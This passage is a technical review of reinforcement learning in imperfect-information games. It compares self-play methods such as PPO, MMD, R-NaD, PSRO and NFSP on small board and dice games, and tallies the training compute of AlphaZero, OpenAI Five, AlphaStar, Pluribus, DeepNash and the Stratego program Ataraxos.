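Classical Dark Hex is unusual because the first player can always win with a deterministic policy. The first term in the exploitability formula is therefore always 1, and a program's score depends only on how it plays as the first player.

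### 7,000 training runs

Rudolph and colleagues compared NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD with three general policy-gradient methods: MMD, PPO and PPG. PPG is a relative of PPO that trains its value estimates partly in a separate phase. All seven methods used networks with three layers of 512 units. For each game and method, they drew 50 random configurations, mostly by multiplying default settings by powers of two between 1/8 and 8. They trained each one for ten million steps with three random seeds, for a total of 5,250 runs.

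Because the best of 50 configurations may have ranked first by chance, the researchers retrained the top five for each game and method with ten new seeds each, which added 1,750 runs. The full experiment took more than 345,000 CPU hours, or about 49 hours per run.

The three general policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability, with roughly equal scores. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. PSRO did badly in abrupt Dark Hex and both versions of phantom tic-tac-toe, but in classical Dark Hex several of its configurations found an exact equilibrium on some seeds but not others. These successes may be because the first player needs no randomness in classical Dark Hex, so a single good best response is enough.

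Matches between the trained programs gave similar results. The last three columns of the table give MMD's average reward per game against each rival, with the players alternating seats.

| Game | Information sets | Value to first player | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
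| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Dark Hex has no draws, so an average of 0.52 means winning 76% of the games. MMD, PPO and PPG never beat one another by more than 0.03.

Even the best-performing algorithms stayed some way from equilibrium. In a check of their MMD code, Rudolph and colleagues measured an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. In a game without draws, 0.20 means that an attacker wins 60% of the time. Discounted CFR, a table-based variant that gives early rounds less weight, reached about 0.001 or lower in both games after 512 iterations. Each iteration covers the whole game, so it uses far more information than a sampled step. CFR is the better choice for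 anyone who knows the rules of a game this small and can store the table, so the comparison matters for games where that is impossible.

The table-based runs also suggest why NFSP struggled. Even with exact best responses, fictitious play had an exploitability of 0.10 to 0.29 after 512 iterations in the two phantom tic-tac-toe games and abrupt Dark Hex, so better networks alone would not have made NFSP perform well.

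PSRO faces a trade-off between the quality of its best responses and their number, because training each one for longer uses up the budget of ten million steps after fewer best responses. In the main experiment, each best response trained for 125 to 8,000 games. When Rudolph and colleagues raised the range to between 2,500 and 160,000 games, the results on the four board games got worse. In abrupt Dark Hex, the cutoff score for the best tenth of configurations rose from 0.75 to 0.93, where higher is worse and 1 is the maximum.

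PPO's poor reputation in these games may come largely from one setting, the entropy coefficient, which is the weight of the entropy bonus. Averaged over the games, the general policy-gradient methods did best with a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven widely used software libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. Those defaults suit single-agent problems, where randomness is mainly a way to explore and can fade. In a game with hidden information, the final policy often has to stay random.

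### How far the result reaches

Rudolph and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their abstract. They say that they have not established their hypothesis and that the ranking of methods was inconsistent across their five games. Four of the games are closely related and have no dice or cards. They added the fifth, Liar's Dice, after the original version of the paper. They tested only one method from each rival family, although PSRO alone has dozens of variants. Preliminary experiments suggested that every method was still improving when training stopped at ten million steps.

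The starting values somewhat favoured the policy-gradient methods. Their default entropy coefficient of 0.05 came from earlier work on MMD, whereas NFSP started largely from settings meant for Leduc poker. R-NaD's default schedule resets the reference policy only after 50,000 training steps. If these are network updates, a batch size of 256 allows at most about 39,000 of them in ten million moves, so the reference never changes. The tuning varied both the reset interval and the batch size, so the reference may have changed in some configurations. Samuel Sokota, the lead author of the MMD paper, also co-wrote the comparison. The researchers ask readers to scrutinise how they tuned the competing methods, and they published every run and all the code.

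Newer work on the rival methods hasn't settled the matter. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) tests two improved neural versions of CFR in eight games, but its listed opponents are NFSP, two older policy-gradient methods and two earlier neural CFR methods, not PPO or MMD. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) presents a PSRO variant that is less exploitable than the other PSRO versions tested. Its test games include Leduc, three-card Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice with one three-sided die per player. These methods might also do well on the larger games.

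Results from other games mostly agree with those from the 7,000 runs. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) compared several methods in a takeover auction game with about 6,655 states. PPG reached an exploitability of 0.0007, with similar results across all five seeds. PPO averaged 0.031 but varied a lot between seeds, a simpler policy-gradient method stalled near 0.37, and NFSP did not converge within the shared budget. So the choice among policy-gradient methods can matter more than the five board and dice games suggest. In *BluffJAX* (2026), Deep CFR, an early neural version of CFR, came close to equilibrium in Kuhn poker after 100 iterations but performed poorly in Leduc.

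*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, which shares an author with the 7,000-run study, traces part of PPO's error to luck in the opponent's later moves. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, both of the first player's actions are worth 0 on average, but in any single game the chosen action earns 1 or −1, depending on what the opponent randomly picks. PPO's usual advantage estimate, GAE, attributes that luck to the action, even if the value network is perfect. In most single-agent problems this noise fades as the policy becomes more certain, but here it persists because an equilibrium policy stays random.

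The paper's remedy is a value network that receives the hidden information during training and scores each action separately. The program can then average over the moves a player might have made instead of relying on the one it made. In abrupt Dark Hex, abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe and a version of Liar's Dice, this cut exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of PPO, MMD and PPG, while using about 5% more computation. In the three-player card game Dou Dizhu, the program overtook the previous best program after about 40% as many training steps. The paper improves on the favoured methods but doesn't test NFSP, PSRO or CFR, so it doesn't show how the favoured methods rank against those three.

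### A reference policy that moves

The entropy bonus pulls every action towards the same probability, including actions that are never good. *EMAgnet* (June 2026) examines how much this harms play in "control games", where a player makes each decision by walking to a square on a grid. In the rock-paper-scissors version, the grid is 5 by 5, each of the three action squares is four steps away, and the player has exactly four moves. The player can go in one of four directions or stay put at each step, so there are 625 possible sequences of moves, of which at most 18 end on an action square. A player who ends anywhere else forfeits, which is worse than an ordinary loss.

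A uniformly random player therefore forfeits at least 97% of the time, and the bonus pushes the policy toward random play at every step. If the bonus weakens during training, then by the time it is weak enough for the player to reach the squares reliably, the bonus may be too weak to make the player mix between them. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, the policy then settled close to a single action.

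The proposed fix adapts the slowly moving magnet that Sokota and colleagues had tried in small tabular games. The reference is now a second copy of the network, with weights θ_ref that trail the weights θ of the policy in training:

new θ_ref = (1 − κ) × θ_ref + κ × θ

With κ = 0.001, for example, a set of weights loses half its influence on the reference after about 700 updates. A penalty on the distance between the player's policy and the reference policy replaces most or all of the entropy bonus. As the player stops making useless moves, their probability under the reference gradually falls. The reference still gives weight to actions that were good until recently, which counteracts the cycling from rock to paper to scissors.

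The trailing copy, made by averaging network weights, was often less exploitable than the policy it trailed. Averaging weights is not the same as averaging policies, and no theorem guarantees that it produces a good policy. The table gives average exploitability over 24 seeds. Both uniform columns show PPO with an entropy bonus, which is weakened on a different schedule in each.

| Game | Uniform, linear | Uniform, power law | Moving reference, final policy | Moving reference, trailing copy |
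|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors variant | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| The same with a grid | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Four-card Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| The same with a grid | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| The same with a grid | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The rock-paper-scissors variant is the cleanest test. The differences between the methods are not statistically significant without the grid, but with it the trailing copy has about half the exploitability of the better uniform method. The moving reference also learned faster with the grid, converging within 2 million steps, while the linear schedule made no progress for about 7 million. Adding one forfeit button to the ordinary game was enough to put the trailing copy ahead, at 0.201 against 0.338.

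Every method had the same tuning budget of 700 configurations with three seeds each, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the results. But the underlying games are tiny, and the only baselines are versions of PPO with a uniform reference. R-NaD also uses a reference that changes as the player improves, but in jumps, so a direct comparison would show whether moving the reference continuously matters.

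### Learning a model of the game

A program can also use fewer samples by learning the rules of a game from limited play and then practising in its own simulation of the game. Holeček and Lisý built such a system, NashDreamer, in September 2026. One network learns to predict observations, rewards and legal actions. A policy-gradient method, either R-NaD or MMD, then trains the policy on both real and simulated games.

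The model must be trained on both players' actions, because it cannot distinguish a change in the opponent's behavior from a change in the rules if it has only one player's actions. When the data includes both, nine observations are enough to learn rock-paper-scissors completely, one for each combination of actions. In a test with altered payoffs, a model given only one player's actions became less accurate as it trained.

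In phantom tic-tac-toe, R-NaD with the learned model reached the same exploitability as R-NaD alone in about a quarter of the real moves. The model also helped in Goofspiel with five cards, but only about as much as training again on stored games. In the smallest games, the model could do little for MMD, which had nearly converged before the model was ready for use.

For two larger games, Holeček and Lisý trained attackers with a fixed budget and reported the best attacker's winnings. The table shows these winnings after 30,000 training batches, summed over both seats. They are lower bounds on the true values.

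| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship, 5-by-5 board |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| MMD with learned model | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| R-NaD | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| R-NaD with learned model | 0.17 | 1.17 |

In each game, the model improved the method that was already stronger but not the other. The gain in Goofspiel is uncertain because R-NaD's results varied widely between seeds. The same Goofspiel programs showed no difference in win rate when they played each other, so match results alone would not have revealed any improvement.

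R-NaD's clear lead over MMD in Goofspiel also conflicts with the ranking from the 7,000 runs. MMD used that study's general settings in every game, so better tuning might close the gap, but the result supports the warning that findings on 3-by-3 boards may not generalize.

In Leduc poker, the learned model made R-NaD perform worse. The model could not track which cards the players held. Holeček and Lisý trace this to a part of the training that penalises the model for events it could not have predicted. Even a perfect model incurs this penalty, in proportion to how random the game is, and they prove that in some games a model that leaves out the random event scores better overall. Cutting the penalty tenfold brought performance close to that of R-NaD with stored games, but the model still sometimes dealt both players the same card.

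Training the model and playing the imagined games also take computation, so using fewer real moves may not reduce the total. The method may not be worthwhile for a board game that a computer can simulate millions of times an hour. Holeček and Lisý have other uses in mind, such as automated defence of computer networks, where a realistic test environment is slow and each real interaction takes longer than an update to the neural network.

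## Compute records of the large training runs

Between 2017 and 2022, five programs that learned by self-play reached expert or superhuman level in games far larger than those of the controlled comparisons. One of them cost about $144 in rented processor time to train. The others used hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, in some cases for months. The size of the game explains only part of this range. A simple formula separates the other causes:

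cost = games played × steps per game × computation per step × search × opponents × development

The search factor is the number of positions the program evaluates to choose one move in training, or 1 if the program plays directly from its policy. The opponents factor is the number of agents trained for each final agent the researchers want. The development factor accounts for failed runs, restarts and tuning, and equals the computation of the whole project divided by that of one clean final run.

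### AlphaZero and the price of search

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop of three steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation follows promising or little-explored moves to a new position, which a neural network evaluates.
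2. The program picks a move with probability proportional to how often the simulations tried it.
3. After the game, it adjusts the network to predict the winner and to imitate the move frequencies from the search.

The search usually plays better than the network alone, which gives the network a stronger player to imitate, but it multiplies the compute by a search factor of about 800. In Go, AlphaZero played 21 million training games. At a typical 150 moves per game and 200 milliseconds of search per move, those games would take 175,000 hours of search. Silver and colleagues generated them in 34 hours on 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, which comes to 170,000 chip-hours. The formula's estimate is therefore close to the recorded figure if each chip searched one move at a time.

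Training the network took little compute compared with generating the games. Another 64 TPUs trained it on 2.9 billion positions, about as many as the games contained. For each position it learned from, the program evaluated hundreds of others.

In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins and 8 losses, and a version of its Go-playing predecessor AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. None of these opponents had trained against AlphaZero. In a later match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, with more thinking time, Google DeepMind (2018) reported 155 wins and six losses for AlphaZero.

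Published estimates of the compute used to train AlphaZero for Go vary. A training time of 34 hours comes to about 20 TPU-years. VentureBeat gives 13 days for the version published in 2018, or about 178 TPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) puts the main run at 41 TPU-years.

### OpenAI Five and the price of development

Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five heroes. A game lasts about 45 minutes, in which the program OpenAI Five took about 20,000 steps, compared with 150 moves in Go. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained OpenAI Five with PPO and no search, as they report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

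The current policy played against itself in 80% of training games and against an older version in the other 20%. Mixing in older versions is a common guard against cycling. These versions are stored copies that need no extra training, so the opponents factor stays at 1.

The run required a lot of computation because each game had many steps and each step took many operations. The program learned from roughly a million steps a second for 180 days. That is about 1.6 × 10¹³ steps, equal to nearly 800 million games or more than 60,000 years of play. At each step, five copies of a network with 159 million weights controlled the five heroes. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each copy at each step, for a total of about 860 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second.) Berner and colleagues report 770, give or take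 50.

Part of that computation went toward making training faster. In small-scale tests, training with batches eight times as large reached a given skill level only about 2.5 times sooner, so it used about three times as much computation. Berner and colleagues thought this penalty might shrink later in training. Reusing old data did not save computation, because learning from each step two or three times could halve the speed of training.

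The project also gives a rare measurement of the development factor. Over ten months, the team changed the program's code and network, and the publisher changed the game. The team transferred the old network's skill to the new design more than twenty times, instead of starting again after each change. It then trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun needed 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth as much as the original, and won over 98% of its games against the finished OpenAI Five.

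The development factor was therefore about 5. The extra computation had some value, because the team learned from the long run which settings to use for Rerun. But anyone who starts from a finished training recipe can skip most of it, so a first success takes more computation than repeating it.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0 in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that its opponents abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once. The program played a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without certain items, and used hand-written rules to buy equipment.

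### The AlphaStar league

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a high level in 2019 with a more elaborate set of opponents. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give two reasons why plain self-play was not enough.

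Self-play can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and it seldom discovers new strategies. An agent that fights well with ground units does worse when it first builds aircraft, so training steers it away from aircraft before it learns to use them. AlphaStar therefore started by imitating 971,000 human games, and a penalty later kept it close to human play. It used a "league" of agents to deal with the cycling.

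StarCraft players choose one of three races, each with its own units. The league had three main agents, one per race, and nine other agents whose job was to find weaknesses:

- **Main agents** played 35% of their games in ordinary self-play and 50% against stored players from the whole history of the league. The other 15% were against earlier main agents that they could no longer beat and past main exploiters. Every two billion steps, each main agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league.
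- **Main exploiters**, one per race, trained against the current main agents. If they seldom won, they could practise on older copies first. Once a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after four billion steps, it added a copy to the league and went back to the policy learned from human games.
- **League exploiters**, two per race, trained against all stored players to find strategies that nobody in the league could handle. They added copies under a similar 70% rule, or after two billion steps, and then had a 25% chance of starting again from the human policy.

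Exploiters could be weak players overall. A main exploiter could specialise in one simple trick, which the main agents then faced in training until they learned to stop it.

The main agents also chose their stored opponents unevenly. If an agent beat an opponent with probability x, it picked that opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where p controls how strongly it favours hard opponents. With p = 2, three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would get 1%, 28% and 71% of the games. Fictitious self-play would give each a third, including the opponent that the agent already beats 90% of the time.

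DeepMind trained twelve agents to get the three it wanted, which gives an opponents factor of 4. Each agent used 32 TPUs for 44 days, with about 4,200 CPU cores running 16,000 games at a time for it. The paper's figures for learning speed imply that each agent learned from roughly 1,100 years of play.

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the system in shorter runs on one map with one race. The table gives ratings on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0.

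| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters | 1,824 |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 |
| Main agents only, half self-play and half hard stored opponents | 1,540 |
| Self-play only | 1,519 |
| Hard stored opponents only | 1,273 |
| All stored opponents equally often | 1,143 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Self-play training without human data | 149 |

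Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the rating by 284 points, which corresponds to winning about three games in four. Exploiters also need their own hardware, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

Self-play alone scored almost as well as the half-and-half mix, but it forgot more. Its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mix, and this weakness barely affects an ordinary rating.

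Human data made the largest difference. Without it, the agent rated below the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which was rated 418. A longer run might have found good strategies without human data, but at these compute budgets human games replaced a great deal of exploration. AlphaStar's compute use therefore doesn't measure how much compute it takes to learn StarCraft from scratch.

The finished league contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents. This fits the hypothesis that cycles become rarer at high levels of skill, though the main agents had also trained specifically to keep beating their predecessors.

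AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, but this didn't show that it could beat the best players. It played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that these conditions do not measure how well it would do against opponents who could play it repeatedly.

### Pluribus and cheap poker

Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in the same year, cost a tiny fraction as much to train. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm report training it in eight days on one 64-core server, using 12,400 core-hours and no GPUs. They put the price at about $144. The 7,000 training runs on small board and dice games used nearly 28 times as much processor time as Pluribus.

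Pluribus used a sampled version of counterfactual regret minimisation, with tables instead of neural networks. Several features of poker made this cheap:

- A hand has only four betting rounds, so games are short.
- Many situations are nearly the same. A bet of $201 hardly differs from one of $200, so Pluribus considered between 1 and 14 bet sizes at a time. It also grouped similar hands, such as a nine-high and a ten-high straight.
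- One simulated hand teaches a lot, because the method also scores the actions not taken. Pluribus skipped clearly bad actions in 95% of rounds.
- The trained policy could be coarse, because Pluribus refined it during play.

That refinement is test-time search, which moves part of the computation from training to play. After the first betting round, Pluribus solved a more detailed version of its current situation, which took between 1 and 33 seconds on two processors. It had to account for every hand it might hold, not just its actual one, because a player who bets only with good cards reveals to opponents when its hand is strong.

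Looking a few moves ahead is also harder in poker than in chess. If a search in rock-paper-scissors assumes that the opponent always picks each action with equal probability, every action looks equally good, and the program may settle on always playing rock. Pluribus avoided this by letting each player choose among four ways of continuing beyond the search limit: the trained policy and versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. An unbalanced plan then does badly against at least one of them. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* names this shortened search as one reason Pluribus needed little computing power.

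Libratus, an earlier program also by Brown and Sandholm, needed about 15 million core-hours for two-player poker, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Pluribus used about 1/1,200 as many for a game with more players, so better methods reduced the compute by more than the extra players increased it.

Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 2.5, over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets.) In another 10,000 hands, with five copies of Pluribus against one professional, it won 3.2 big blinds per hundred, with a standard error of 1.5. Both results are statistically significant, but the sizes of the margins are uncertain.

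With six players, Pluribus had no equilibrium guarantee, so Brown and Sandholm made beating strong humans the goal. They note that people had learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs with practice, perhaps because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium. Pluribus's results stayed steady over 12 days of play, but 10,000 hands are a short test for hidden weaknesses.

### DeepNash and billions of games

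The shortcuts used in poker are hard to apply to Stratego because a poker player holds one of about a thousand pairs of cards, while a Stratego player starts with one of about 10³³ set-ups. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) considered existing search methods unworkable for Stratego. Their program, DeepNash, instead learned a policy by self-play with R-NaD, the method that repeatedly resets its reference policy.

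DeepNash trained without search and played up to about 260 times as many games as AlphaZero did in Go. It made up to 7.21 million updates from 768 games each, or about 5.5 billion games. It used 768 groups of TPUs for learning and 256 for playing, whereas AlphaZero used nearly all its chips for playing. Perolat and colleagues do not say how long the training took, so the total computation is unknown.

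DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and came third in both its 2022 and all-time rankings. The paper describes this as expert level, but it isn't superhuman, since two people were rated higher on each list. The trained network reached this level with the help of hand-written rules, which removed very unlikely moves and some obvious blunders during play and tracked what opponents had revealed.

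The paper also states that DeepNash converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The match results can't establish this, and nobody had measured how much a dedicated opponent could win against the program.

### The records side by side

| Program | Hardware and training time | Chip-years | Training games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess (2017) | 5,064 TPUs, 9 hours | 5 | 44 million | Beat Stockfish |
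| AlphaZero, Go (2017) | 5,064 TPUs, 34 hours | 20 | 21 million | Beat AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Up to 1,536 GPUs for learning, and other machines for play; 180 days | Up to 760 for learning | About 800 million* | Beat world champions in a restricted game |
| AlphaStar (2019) | 384 TPUs, 44 days | 46 | About 60 million per agent* | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| Pluribus (2019) | 64 processor cores, 8 days | 1.4 core-years | Not reported | Beat professionals |
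| DeepNash (2022) | 1,024 groups of TPUs, time not reported | Unknown | 5.5 billion | Third on Gravon |

\* Estimated from the reported learning speed and game length.

The chip-years give only a rough comparison because the chips differ in speed. First-generation TPUs generated AlphaZero's games, and Google DeepMind rates each one as about equal to a high-end consumer graphics card for running a neural network. AlphaStar used newer TPUs with eight cores each. Pluribus used CPU cores, each of which is far slower than either kind of TPU at running a neural network.

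The number of games is an even worse measure of the total computation used. AlphaZero played the fewest Go games because it used so much computation on each move, whereas DeepNash needed so little per move that it could play billions of games.

### How much of the cost was method

Go allows a cleaner comparison, because two teams trained strong programs on the same type of chip. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, used 2,000 V100 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. Wu's KataGo became stronger than ELF after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is about a fiftieth of ELF's total. It also started from random play and used no human games.

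KataGo reduced three factors of the cost formula. The first was search. Learning to judge positions calls for many quick games, because each game provides only one noisy result. Learning to choose moves calls for slower games, because every deep search provides a training example. KataGo therefore searched deeply on a random quarter of turns and lightly on the rest, and it learned only from the deep searches. At first it used 600 simulations for deep searches and 100 for light ones, an average of 225 per move, compared with 800 for AlphaZero and 1,600 for ELF.

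KataGo also reduced computation per step by starting with a small network. By Wu's rough measure, evaluating this network once took about 1/24 as much computation as evaluating the final network, which KataGo began using only after 7.5 days.

KataGo learned more from each game and needed only 4.2 million games. Its network predicted the final score and who would own each point on the board, as well as the winner. If a player loses because of a mistake in one corner, the ownership of that corner shows where the mistake was, which the result alone can't show.

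Wu measured the techniques by removing them one at a time in two-day runs:

| Technique removed | Increase in training needed |
|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65 times |
| Network layers that summarise the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and rules for ending games | 1.55 times |
| Mixing deep and light searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
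| Forcing the search to explore, then discarding bad moves from the training data | 1.25 times |

These factors multiply to a saving of about ninefold. Four of the techniques could work in many other games and account for a factor of 3.6, while the two that rely on knowledge of Go account for a factor of 2.6. Wu suspects that the short tests understate the gains, and attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation. The fiftyfold saving over ELF is well supported, but its causes are only partly known. Wu never tested KataGo against AlphaZero.

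Training budgets still grew after training became cheaper. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), later KataGo networks trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 V100 GPU-days, about 29 times the compute of the original run, and programs built to attack them could still beat them. In Stratego, a 2025 program surpassed DeepNash's expert level at a far lower cost.

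## How training costs fell in Stratego and Generals.io

In November 2025 six researchers announced Ataraxos, a Stratego program that had beaten the most successful human player in the game's history and cost less than $8,000 to train. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) put its compute cost at roughly 1/500 of DeepNash's. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

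Ataraxos saved that much by playing fewer games and making each one cheaper. In 2026, a second group used much the same method for Generals.io, an online strategy game. Each game became far cheaper, but the program played many more of them than its predecessor had.

### The match and the bill

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and spent more than 600 weeks ranked first in the world, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of his 20 games against the program Ataraxos. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. If the two were equally strong, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 series. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, so he could look for a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next. Twenty games are too few to estimate precisely how much stronger Ataraxos is.

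Ataraxos has never played DeepNash because, according to what DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues, DeepNash's code no longer works. Indirect evidence suggests a large gap in strength between them. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) announced in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* that DeepNash had mastered the game, but most strong players had left the Gravon site by the time it competed there. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced, including Niemeijer.

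Ataraxos was trained on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs for a week and then on four of them for four more days, a total of 3,072 GPU-hours (16 × 168 + 4 × 96). For DeepNash, Sokota and colleagues had to rely on its corresponding author's memory that training took two to three months on TPU v3 chips.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes, 2–3 months | 16 H100s for 7 days, 4 for 4 days | |
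| Cost at 2025 rental prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 | About 500 times |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million | 34 times |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | About 50 billion | 100–200 times |

Dividing 500 by 34 gives a drop of about 15-fold in the cost of each game. The games did not get much shorter. DeepNash's figures work out to between 900 and 1,800 examples per game, which suggests that it trained on every step, and Ataraxos played about 1,280 steps per game. So the cost of each step must also have fallen about 15-fold. One training technique, described below, accounts for a factor of about 2.5. The remaining factor of six covers newer chips, a faster simulator and everything else, which the published figures don't let us separate.

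These estimates are rough because they rest on a recollection and on rental prices from two different providers. Still, playing fewer games saved more than reducing the cost of each game, and the comparison probably understates the saving from fewer games because Ataraxos also became the stronger player.

### Three networks

Stratego players first arrange their pieces in secret, then take turns moving them. Ataraxos uses a separate neural network for each phase and a third to guess the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. All three are transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

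The setup network has 12.6 million weights and places the 40 pieces one square at a time. It learns only from the final results of games played from its setups. The move network has 14.7 million weights. It chooses a piece and a destination, and predicts whether the player will win, lose or draw. The two networks train together because the setup network produces the starting positions for the move network.

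The belief network is the largest, with 57.1 million weights. It trains after the other two networks are finished, on games between copies of them, and learns to predict the types of the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player has seen so far.

During self-play, each GPU ran 1,536 games at once, with the current networks playing both sides and no pool of older opponents. After 202 moves in each game, the program updated its networks and then continued the same games. Sixteen GPUs produced about 5 million moves per round of training, and the week's run had about 42,000 rounds.

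Sokota and colleagues built a good deal of knowledge about the game into the networks' inputs. The move network takes in 455 feature maps of the board, plus the last 32 moves. The maps record which pieces have threatened, fled from or protected others, and how each lost piece died, all of which a good human player watches for. The program learned by itself how to use this information, but it didn't have to discover that the information mattered.

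### Weaker penalties and smaller steps

The move network's update is PPO with two penalties. For each training example it increases

clipped PPO gain − 0.1 × distance from the policy that played the game − α × distance from a reference policy

The reference policy picks a random movable piece, then a random legal move for that piece. Choosing evenly among all legal moves would favour Scouts, which can move any number of squares. With both penalties, the update has the same form as magnetic mirror descent.

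The strength of the second penalty in round t is α = 0.05/t^0.3, so it falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 by the end. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, stays constant for about 2,300 rounds and then falls 20-fold. The program takes large steps under a strong penalty early on and small steps under a weak penalty later, which is the recommended pattern in the theory of small games. The convergence theorem for magnetic mirror descent does not cover a fading penalty or neural networks.

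Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the penalty too slowly left the program weaker than it could have been. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, then lost most of its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. They compare the penalty to a reserve of energy that training uses up.

### 1,280 steps for 1.6 bits

The training run took 208 billion steps over 163 million finished games. Each game ended in a win, a loss or a draw, so its result carried at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. Together, the results carried at most about 260 million bits, or 32 megabytes. Apart from the rules, they were the program's only evidence about which moves were good.

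The move network's own predictions help to spread that evidence over the steps. Write v₀ for the predicted result at a player's current position, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and v₁, v₂ and so on for the predictions at that player's next positions. The program estimates a move's advantage, meaning how much better than expected it turned out, as

advantage = ½ v₁ + ¼ v₂ + ⅛ v₃ + … − v₀

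If the prediction is 0.10 before a move and 0.30 at every position after it, the move gets an advantage of 0.20. A capture that reveals a strong piece gets credit within a few moves, long before the game ends. The predictions must be roughly right for this to work, and training adjusts them toward later predictions and final results.

In most positions little changes, and the advantage is close to zero. Ataraxos therefore trains only on the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative, and drops any whose advantage is below 0.01 in size. This advantage filtering made each round about 2.5 times faster. It also made the program learn more from the same number of steps and end up stronger, which Sokota and colleagues say they cannot yet explain.

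Training also worked better when games ended in a draw after 100 moves without a battle, instead of the 200 used online, even though the program later played under the 200-move rule. The shorter limit may have discouraged the program from wasting moves.

### Search as one more update

Ataraxos searches only when it plays a real opponent. Before each move it does the following:

1. The belief network draws possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. The number of draws is about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves.
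2. For each legal move and each draw, the program makes the move and lets the move network play both sides for another 39 steps.
3. It averages the predicted results at the end of these continuations, which gives a value q(a) for each move a.
4. It adjusts the trained policy π with these values and picks a move at random from the new policy.

The fourth step uses the formula

new π(a) ∝ [exp(q(a)) × ρ(a)^0.002 × π(a)^0.02]^(1/0.022)

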